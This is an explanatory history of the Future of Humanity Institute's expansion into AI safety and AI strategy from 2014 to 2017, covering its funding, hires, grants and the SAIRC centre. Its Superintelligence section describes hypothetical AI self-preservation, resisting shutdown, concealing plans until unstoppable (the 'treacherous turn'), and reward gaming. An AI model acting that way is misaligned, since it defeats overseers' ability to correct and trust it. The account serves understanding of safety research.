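# The Future of Humanity Institute's expansion into AI safety and AI strategy, 2014–2017

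## What was the Future of Humanity Institute before it expanded?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its researchers studied how new technologies might affect human life, what might end it, and how to reason about such questions with so little evidence. FHI is best known for its work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). That work grew quickly after Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In its first years, FHI was a handful of people on temporary contracts, and AI was one of many topics they studied.

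### A small share of a very large gift

James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, provided the money to start FHI. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) traces how some of it reached Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made a case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over. Bostrom told Ough that he can no longer say which dinner happened when, and that there was no single turning point.

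FHI's share was modest. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) puts the original grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or around £200,000 a year, which covered the director and three salaried researchers. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns readers that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

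The institute belonged to both Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created to work across the university's departments. The School's other institutes worked on specific problems, while FHI's job was to scan for long-term ones. Its offices were in Littlegate House, which it shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and other small university centres.

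A lack of money shaped FHI's early research. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was the Oxford part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities. The Oxford team studied drugs and other ways of improving cognition. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the group produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that some of this work served the grants more than the mission. In an online discussion that Sandberg reproduces, a member of the institute blamed the problem on a shortage of unrestricted donations: "we have to chase academic funding pots".

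Alongside enhancement, FHI worked on what Bostrom had named existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. By this definition, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people, while a plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be, because the survivors could rebuild. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on asteroids, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other dangers, and FHI held a conference on the same theme, with AI as one of several dangers on the programme.

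### The turn to AI

By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. Academic interest in it was still strong, but the FHI researchers had come to think it would matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until AI became the subject of the book.

FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the first Winter Intelligence Conference, on 14–17 January 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, gave a talk, and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. The second Winter Intelligence Conference, in December 2012, ran alongside an established research conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle the full range of intellectual tasks rather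 than one. FHI's half dealt with the impacts and risks of such systems. Between the two conferences, an AGI study group at the institute discussed Bostrom's draft as it developed, and its members also wrote their own papers.

FHI also hired people to work on the subject. Stuart Armstrong arrived in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers. They were less specialised than that description suggests. In 2013 Armstrong published a defence of one of Bostrom's central claims about AI, but the papers that Timelines Wiki lists for him in 2012 and 2013 are about how a being might survive indefinitely by copying itself and how fast a civilisation could spread between galaxies. FHI's work on AI at this stage was mostly argument, with some surveys of expert opinion, and it had not yet recruited people who built and trained learning systems.

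The institute also received funding for work beyond AI. A second Martin School grant, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, went to a broader programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The next large sum, £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, came from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg calls that work useful but not a natural fit.

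### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every area. The case for worrying about one starts from two claims he had already made in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The first, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" he means only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a brilliant planner could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions (a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). One philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover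 moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and do move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely real machines are to have any particular goal.

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals will usually help an agent, whatever its final goal. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers didn't make it value its own survival. It has a similar reason to keep its goal from being changed, since a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. Extra computing power, better technology and more raw materials are useful for almost anything. The computer scientist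 Stephen Omohundro had made much the same point in 2008. Together, the two claims imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would compete with people for matter and energy because it needs both to make them.

This would be an ordinary engineering hazard if people could watch it develop and correct it. Bostrom's third step is that they might not have time. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 passage on an "intelligence explosion" Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints: designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design still better machines. Bostrom turned this into a simple relation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimization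 power, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers do most of the work of improving the system, the effort applied (O) changes slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of that work itself, and O rises with its intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and the difficulty of further improvement (R) stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R rises as fast as O, I grows at a constant rate. A project whose system was growing exponentially could get far enough ahead of every rival to impose its goals on the world, whatever they were.

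So Bostrom argues that the control problem has to be solved beforehand, for two reasons. The first is that goals are hard to state. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) compares the machine to a genie that grants what was asked and not what was meant. He quotes Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people "safe and happy" and might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The second reason is that the usual remedy, switching the machine off, may fail. Bostrom pointed out on the Oxford University Press blog (2014) that a superintelligent agent could foresee the attempt and take precautions. It might also behave well while it is weak and conceal its plan until nobody can stop it, which Bostrom (2014) calls the "treacherous turn" in his book. Good behaviour in early testing therefore proves little.

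### How readers took it in 2014

The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It ranked 17th on *The New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August, unusually high for a dense work by an Oxford philosopher. The timing helped. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* reported that year that Google had just bought DeepMind and set up an AI safety and ethics board, and that deep learning, a method loosely modelled on the brain, was spreading through the large technology companies. Elon Musk and then Bill Gates praised the book publicly. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) judged it "terribly important".

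Computer scientists were harder to persuade. Ernest Davis of New York University, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), thought Bostrom's opening survey of routes to superintelligence was the best available, but that the rest of the book was seriously flawed. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, and assumes that power rises with it. Elephants, he noted, have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. Davis also thought the ethical problem was overrated. He argued that a machine good enough to manipulate people would have to understand what people consider moral, so its makers could forbid it to do anything that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. They could also bury an off switch, or a small grenade, where the machine could not reach it.

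The ethical point is weaker than it looks, because a skilled manipulator understands morality without following it, and the orthogonality thesis describes this gap. Davis does make the problem smaller, though. If understanding comes with ability, designers need only direct a system towards a concept it already has, instead of writing out human values in code. The buried grenade works only if someone sees a reason to set it off, and a machine waiting for the right moment to act would not give them one.

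Brundage collects several objections to Bostrom's third step, and these are more serious. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills with no single place to improve them, so one project could hardly advance faster than the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up, which casts doubt on the O in the equation. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, suspected that growing complexity might block further gains in intelligence, which would mean that R rises steeply. If any of them is right, machines would improve slowly enough for people to find faults in weak systems before building strong ones, and the case for solving everything in advance would be much weaker. Bostrom had not ruled out a slow rise, and in 2014 nobody had a system that could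 test these claims.

Brundage seems about right that the book defeats the view that an intelligence explosion can be ignored, though it does not settle whether one will happen. To defeat that view, Bostrom needs to show only that there is a real chance of a fast rise in machine intelligence and that the problem of controlling it is hard enough to take decades. Many newspaper critics missed this and answered him by listing what current AI could not do. Brundage complained instead that Bostrom urges AI projects in the last chapters to cooperate and to develop superintelligence only for the good of all, but hardly explains how to get competing companies to do so.

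### The work the book called for

Two kinds of research follow from the argument, and FHI later pursued both. Technical AI safety is research in computer science and mathematics on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Suppose a maker of robot vacuum cleaners scores each machine by the dust it picks up. A machine that learns to tip out its bag and collect the same dust again scores well but leaves the floor dirty. Finding a better way to score the machine, or a way to step in when it goes wrong, is a technical safety problem.

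Much of FHI's later technical work dealt with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. People train dogs in a similar way, by giving a dog a biscuit when it sits so that it sits more often. In software, the reward is a number, and the agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, to collect more of it. Because the agent is trained to maximize reward over time, it may give up a small reward now for a larger one later. This lets people study Bostrom's worry on a small scale, since an agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruption.

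AI strategy was FHI's name for the study of how states, firms and institutions will and should shape the development of advanced AI. Later writers mostly call it AI governance. For example, two carmakers that are close to selling a driverless car might both want another year of testing, but each fears that the other will launch first. Better engineering alone will not remove that pressure, but a common testing rule might.

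Both lines of work were expensive, and in the autumn of 2014 FHI still relied on what was left of its Martin School money, Amlin's contract and private gifts. On 26 September, when the book had just gone on sale in America, Dewey posted an appeal titled "The Future of Humanity Institute Could Make Use of Your Money" on the discussion site LessWrong.

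## Who paid for the expansion, and how large did it become?

Five days after Dewey's appeal, FHI thanked a donor called the Investling Group for a gift, which Timelines Wiki lists without an amount. Private gifts had never made up much of FHI's income. Sandberg attributes 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20%, or £760,000, to private donors. These percentages fit the sums he reports only if he left out two large awards that FHI researchers won in 2015, so they describe FHI before it expanded.

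Both of FHI's main sources of funding were also running out. The Oxford Martin School's funding lasted until 2015, according to the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), and Amlin's lasted until 2016. FHI had to replace most of its income before it could grow.

### Puerto Rico and Elon Musk's $10 million

The first new money came through a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers together to discuss the future of their field. Bostrom spoke there. That month FLI also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Musk then promised $10m for such research. He had praised Bostrom's book months earlier, but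 in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* he gave the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

FLI offered about $6m of this in a first round. Under the rules in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a small team could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for one project, and a larger group could ask for $500,000 to $2m to set up a research centre on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported at the end of March that about 300 applicants had asked for some $100m in total by the 1 March deadline. Reviewers invited about a quarter of them to send full proposals, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7m.

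The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that worked closely with the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. Open Philanthropy explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that there were more good proposals than $6m could cover. FLI also had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2m a year for three years. One-year projects draw only on the first year's money, so a panel that chose several would run short in the first year and have money left over in the third. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 avoided this problem, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

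The people giving and receiving this money knew each other well. Dewey helped run the competition while a research fellow at FHI, and five applicants were current or former FHI employees or associates. Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, had been on FHI's staff until November 2014 and was still an associate. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Its representatives attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring established academics or people already working on AI safety. Their account is somewhat reassuring, though Open Philanthropy had the same ties.

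Sources give FHI's grants from FLI as $1.5m, £1m or $1.8m, depending on the currency and which awards they count. FLI awarded its largest grant, $1.5m, to Bostrom for what became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). This was some £960,000 at about $1.56 to the pound, which the Oxford Martin School rounded up in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). According to Kumar's profiles on FLI's website, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) and *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016), Evans got $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people value from their choices, and Cotton-Barratt got $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work to fund first. The three awards total $1,846,882, which matches the $1.8m that Sandberg reports for FHI researchers.

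FHI had less than that to spend. It shared the SAIRC grant with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Cotton-Barratt was also director of research at a separate Oxford charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Even the full sum would come to only about £400,000 a year over three years, though this was still about twice what the Martin School's original grant had provided.

### A European grant for work on precaution

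In August 2015 the European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2m, more than all the FLI money. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes the aim as finding something better than the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should hold back from a possibly catastrophic technology until scientists have settled how dangerous it is. Bostrom objected that the research needed to settle the question can be dangerous too. For example, finding out whether it is safe to cool the planet artificially may require an experiment on the climate. He also argued that the principle ignores moral uncertainty, such as doubt about how much people owe to future generations, which can matter more to a decision than the remaining scientific doubt.

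Machine intelligence was one of three case studies in the proposal, alongside geoengineering and biotechnology, but the grant supported a good deal of AI work. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, in CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, covers the year to March 2021. It credits the project with a paper by Bostrom on policy for superintelligent AI and a long report by Eric Drexler on how advanced AI might develop. By then the team had replaced geoengineering with a case study on information hazards, true information that could do harm if it spread. Unlike the grant for the enhancement project, this one was broad enough for Bostrom and his colleagues to study what they already thought important.

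### Around 24 people

The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third during the year, to around 24 people, which implies about 18 at the start. The figure of 24 includes support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere, so FHI had fewer researchers than that on its payroll.

Much of the growth in 2016 had little to do with AI. FHI named seven people it had hired that year. The philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves came to set up an institute for the academic study of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Piers Millett worked on biological risks, and Kathryn Mecrow was an administrator. The other three worked on AI: Brundage on policy, Carrick Flynn as a research project manager, and Jan Leike as a machine-learning researcher. Leike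 moved to DeepMind before the end of the year. Three other people also left, including Feng Zhou, who had worked on the Amlin contract.

New pledges in 2016 came to £1.4m. That year, FHI won part of a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years, and Greaves's for four if FHI could not find the money elsewhere.

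When FLI announced its grants in 2015, the Oxford Martin School said FHI would become the world's largest research institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The claim mostly reflects how small the field was, since FHI had fewer than 20 people at the end of that year and several of them worked on other subjects.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) kept growing in 2017, but slowly. According to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), it had secured 50% more office space, to share with the proposed effective altruism institute, and expected to spend about £1.3m over the year. Two people joined that quarter, neither of them a researcher, and two were about to leave. Sandberg says FHI peaked at around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic.

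### Why FHI needed money in the bank

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425, which was not tied to a particular project. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described the grant as "roughly £1.7m", probably because it included an earlier £88,922 for hiring Millett. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) treats that earlier sum as part of the same grant.

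FHI planned to put £1m of the money into its reserves. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons. FHI was spending about £1m a year, and most of its income came from academic grants, which arrive in large and unpredictable amounts. Its unrestricted reserves were about £327,000, enough for four months. The grant would raise them to £1.327m, about a year of spending at the rate planned for 2017.

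Suppose a researcher's grant ends in June and the next one, if FHI wins it, starts in January. If FHI has a year's money in reserve, it can promise the salary in between. Otherwise, the researcher has good reason to start looking for another job in the spring. Reserves also help with hiring, since an offer that depends on a pending grant application is easy to turn down. Evans's position in 2016 illustrates how FHI combined funding from different sources. His job title carried Amlin's name, FHI's annual review placed him in an initiative named after the investor Alexander Tamas, and FLI was paying for his project on human values.

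After the grant, FHI expected its cash and pledges to last until early 2020, with three more hires but no further growth. Open Philanthropy later said its 2017 support had funded part of the Governance of AI Program, the strategy group that FHI launched at the end of that year.

### Open Philanthropy's case and its doubts

Beckstead, a former colleague of FHI's staff, investigated the 2017 grant, and FHI's staff reviewed the write-up before Open Philanthropy published it. He had more reason to soften criticism than to invent it, so the doubts in the write-up deserve more weight than the praise.

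Beckstead's case for the grant rested heavily on Bostrom. He considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant work and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He thought the other researchers had unusual breadth, philosophical sophistication and values in line with effective altruism, a community that Open Philanthropy wanted to strengthen. FHI was also working with DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, and could use the money immediately. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on AI strategy.

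One of Open Philanthropy's doubts was that FHI's junior researchers seemed to get little attention from anyone like a principal investigator, the senior scientist who leads a research group and steers its projects. It thought that with more guidance they might choose better projects or carry them out better. The grant made this more pressing, because FHI planned to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff. By the middle of 2017 FHI was "developing plans" to make its research management more modular. Evans was already supervising three interns, who were helping him study how to prevent catastrophes while a learning agent is in training, and his team had finished a paper on the subject. Sandberg recalls that staff could later set up their own subgroups "with wide autonomy". Such subgroups give junior researchers a leader close at hand, but do less to ensure that each group picks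 a good project.

Open Philanthropy also worried that FHI depended too much on its director. Bostrom had produced a substantial fraction of its most influential work, other grants already covered that work, and he gave junior staff little guidance. Doubling FHI's budget might therefore produce much less than double the results. However, FHI was already producing technical work that did not need Bostrom. Armstrong wrote its most widely reported AI paper of 2016 with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, and in 2017 Evans and the FHI associate Katja Grace, with others, published a large survey of AI researchers. Bostrom was still central to FHI's work on AI strategy. He was the sole author of one of its two main papers in that field in 2016 and wrote the other with Flynn and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe. FHI also relied on him for fundraising, since both the SAIRC grant and the European grant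 were in his name.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, of up to £13.3m, but much of it went unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it altogether. This supports the worry about diminishing returns, though for a reason Open Philanthropy had not listed. Even with more money and more good applicants, FHI might not have grown much faster.

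Open Philanthropy's concern about FHI's limited experience in policy analysis and advocacy was fair, and FHI had begun to address it. Millett had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, so he knew how governments negotiate over dangerous technology, but his field was biology. For AI, FHI had hired Brundage as a policy research fellow and was recruiting an international relations specialist from an American university. Cotton-Barratt had given evidence on AI to a committee of the British Parliament. In early 2017 FHI also took over the policy work of the Global Priorities Project, which it had run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sebastian Farquhar, who had worked on that project's report for the Finnish government, was to leave within months to start a doctorate.

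Open Philanthropy's last doubt was about technical knowledge. It thought that FHI's proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, so its researchers might miss important points or fail to convince specialists. Recent hires with machine-learning backgrounds made Open Philanthropy more hopeful, but FHI had trouble keeping such people. Leike remained an associate after he moved to DeepMind, but he no longer worked in Oxford, and the three people helping Evans in 2017 were interns. FHI seems to have accepted the point about machine learning. In mid-2017 it was looking for more interns with a machine-learning background, and it listed machine-learning research capacity first among the things it would spend more money on.

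## What was the Strategic AI Research Centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge?

The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) was a project that FHI shared with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. FLI gave Bostrom $1.5m for it in 2015. FHI hired two researchers in SAIRC's name, and the two institutes held workshops together.

### Policy before the technology

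The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* is a 190-word public summary of the proposal. In it, the applicants promised to develop policies on advanced AI for governments, industry leaders and others to enact. They worried about both "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and the power of the technology itself.

The applicants cited nuclear fission as a warning, because policy had lagged behind the technology. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938 and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. The applicants thought safety strategies for AI might also take decades to put in place, so they wanted these strategies ready before anyone could build a general-purpose machine that was better than people at most things.

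This argument is weaker if machines improve slowly, because governments could then write rules as problems appear, as they did with cars. The same is true of Bostrom's case for solving the control problem in advance.

The applicants also promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" their policies. Testing was the hardest part, because nobody can try out a rule for superintelligent machines before the machines exist. FHI's staff later studied how governments had handled earlier technologies, modeled how rivals would behave, and asked people to act out scenarios, but these are all weak tests of a policy.

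The summary covers only policy, but the plan had widened by the time FLI announced the grant. The Oxford Martin School described the money as being for "policy and technical research", and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI promised a team that included computer scientists and mathematicians. The centre's name also no longer included the word "policy".

### FHI and its sibling in Cambridge

CSER started in 2012. Sandberg says that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, was instrumental in setting it up. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes" that shared a concern with existential risk but approached it differently.

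When SAIRC began, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was much the smaller of the two partners. It grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, according to its summer update (CSER, 2016). Most of them worked on dangers other than AI or on general questions about risk, including biotechnology, disaster law and the ethics of population. Only one of the new researchers, Yang Liu, had AI as a main subject, and he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. CSER was also short of administrators, because most of its grants did not allow it to hire any.

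Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led SAIRC together, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)'s *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a profile on FLI's website, calls Bostrom SAIRC's director. The award notices from CSER and the Oxford Martin School describe a single grant to both institutes and don't give each one's share. FHI employed the research fellows, wrote the papers and hosted the workshops, some of which CSER helped organise.

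Sandberg dates the start of SAIRC to 2016, while an article that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added to Kumar's page in about 2018 gives 2015. The dates mark different events, as SAIRC won its funding in 2015 and started work in 2016. FLI announced the grant in July 2015, and by that December CSER was already writing about SAIRC as an operating centre. But its first research fellows arrived in 2016, and FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes most of that year's payments to grant winners as first instalments. Sandberg also gives 2016 for a second Cambridge centre, which its founders announced in 2015 and opened the next year, so he seems to date centres from when they began work.

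### Three posts and two appointments

FHI advertised three SAIRC research fellowships in December 2015, with a deadline of noon on 6 January. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) reprints the advert. All three posts were at FHI, and candidates applied through Oxford.

The first was for a technical researcher who could improve on existing solutions to the control problem. FHI encouraged people with a very strong background in machine learning or mathematics to apply even if they had never worked on AI safety, provided they were willing to switch to it. The policy fellow would assess the social and strategic effects of future technologies and analyse what governments could do about them. FHI suggested a background in economics, political science or risk analysis. The strategy fellow would study technologies that were possible in theory but not yet fully developed, and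 work out how they might affect the development of AI. FHI wanted this fellow to have a multidisciplinary background in science, technology or philosophy and "outstanding analytical ability", but did not require a degree in a particular subject.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced in its summer update that it had appointed Leike to the technical post and Brundage to the policy post. FHI's list of its 2016 hires includes nobody in the strategy post. Leike left for DeepMind before the end of the year, so Brundage was the only one of the fellows hired for the advertised posts who was still on FHI's staff at the start of 2017.

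Brundage didn't yet have a doctorate, though FHI had advertised the posts as postdoctoral. According to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017), he had only just defended his dissertation proposal at Arizona State University when FHI offered him the job, and he combined the job with his doctorate from then on. His doctoral programme covered the human and social side of science and technology, which was close to what the advert described. It probably also mattered that few people had any training in AI policy. In 2017 Brundage wrote a guide to AI policy careers for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and FHI said the guide was meant to bring more people into work on AI strategy, which was growing slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* lists FLI among the funders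 of his research.

His early projects show what "testing" a policy could mean in practice. He built a game-theoretic model of openness in AI, describing mathematically how rivals respond to one another's choices, and began to turn it into a computer simulation. He was still working on it in early 2017, but FHI's next two updates don't mention it. That spring he ran a scenario-planning workshop on how AI might develop and began a paper on AI safety agreements whose terms the parties could check and enforce. Checking compliance is central to any treaty, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can tell whether the other side has kept it.

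### Four days on responsible AI development

SAIRC's main joint event in its first year was a four-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) called Policies for Responsible AI Development. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists CSER as co-host. FHI's summer update describes a May 2016 workshop with CSER without naming it, but the topics match closely enough that it must be the same one.

The participants discussed surveillance, how to classify risks, what international governance could do, and where funders could do most to reduce existential risk. They also held "rapid problem attacks". These were probably quick group attempts at a hard question, since Kumar describes a series of brainstorming and analysis exercises. Neither FHI nor Kumar lists the participants or reports any conclusions.

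Work on some of the topics continued. By the end of 2016, FHI researchers and half a dozen volunteers had started a project on surveillance and "structured transparency", which means letting an inspector learn one fact without seeing everything else. For example, a company might prove that it had not trained a model above an agreed size without showing its code to a rival. In 2017 Flynn worked on a version that would use AI and encryption to detect crimes. At CSER, Shahar Avin was working on a way to classify global catastrophes. It would be too much to credit the four-day workshop in May with either project, but it brought together people who were working on related problems.

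FHI also reported to FLI a week-long workshop on the control problem, held in Oxford the same month. Its partner was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rather than CSER. MIRI, a Californian group working on the theory of AI safety, sent ten people. Participants discussed technical problems and strategy, including whether countries might build advanced AI together, as they built the International Space Station.

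### What came of the papers and projects

By the autumn of 2016, FHI had reported three papers and eight continuing projects to FLI. Kumar's page lists them all. Their later history is mixed:

| Reported in 2016 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development | The journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017 |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Armstrong and Orseau | They presented it at a machine-learning conference in June 2016 |
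| Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb project | It came out as a report in 2022 |
| Bostrom and Dafoe on what AI policy should aim for | They released a working paper with Flynn in December 2016; the final version came out in a book in 2020 |
| A paper on decision theory with MIRI | It probably became *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which a philosophy journal published in 2020 |
| Snyder-Beattie's paper on warning shots | No known publication |
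| Ord's paper on AI arms races | No known publication |
| Research on technology forecasting, especially blockchain | No known paper, but FHI held a workshop on AI safety and blockchain in December 2016 |
| Sandberg's research agenda on information hazards | No known publication of the agenda; he was preparing a paper on the subject in 2017 |
| Flynn and Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group | It had eleven research members and over thirty volunteers by the end of 2016 |
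| Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | It opened in October 2016 |

In 2016 FHI told FLI that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted the atomic bomb study by Ord, a philosopher at FHI, but the study did not appear until the Centre for the Governance of AI published it six years later. The decision theory paper is harder to trace. Kumar's page names its FHI author as "Ben Livingston", apparently a slip for Ben Levinstein, who left FHI in the summer of 2016 after writing *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Nate Soares of MIRI. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

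Two of the papers that seem never to have appeared addressed questions central to the proposal. One concerned warning shots, which are accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. If a warning shot is likely, a government can prepare a policy and wait until the accident creates support for it. Without one, it has to act on argument alone. Ord's draft on arms races suggested that developers would have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race if all of them were rational. That would have been encouraging, though the condition is demanding. By 2017 Snyder-Beattie was publishing mainly on biosecurity and Ord was writing a book about existential risk.

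Five of the nine pieces of research on the list were published in some form, a respectable share for such speculative work, since researchers often abandon drafts. It is less clear how much of the research FLI's money paid for. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is on FLI's list of results from Bostrom's grant, but Armstrong had worked at FHI since 2011, his post in 2016 was named after Alexander Tamas, and DeepMind employed his co-author. European Union records list what appears to be the finished version of the paper on the aims of AI policy under Bostrom's European grant, and FLI also counted that paper. FHI combined money from several funders, so each could reasonably list the same paper.

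Even counted generously, the output was small for the money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grant winners by the end of 2016. Its publication list has two under Bostrom's grant, which was about a fifth of the money FLI had awarded. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most grants had one or two years left to run and a computer scientist can write a conference paper faster than a new centre can hire staff. The grant was also for policy work, which is hard to measure by counting papers. But the applicants had promised policies for others to enact, and the 2016 list doesn't include any.

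### The Leverhulme Centre

A new centre at Cambridge soon overshadowed SAIRC. On 3 December 2015, five days before FLI published FHI's job advert, Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust had given £10m for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The grant was about ten times the size of SAIRC's and would last ten years. CSER had developed the proposal with Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, in response to the Trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking".

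The philosopher Huw Price directed the new Leverhulme-funded centre from Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that it also had branches, or "spokes", under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Its remit was wider than SAIRC's, covering nearer problems such as autonomous weapons as well as the long-term questions that concerned Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the centre's most important contributions was to let talented people expect lasting careers in the field, which are hard to build on three-year grants.

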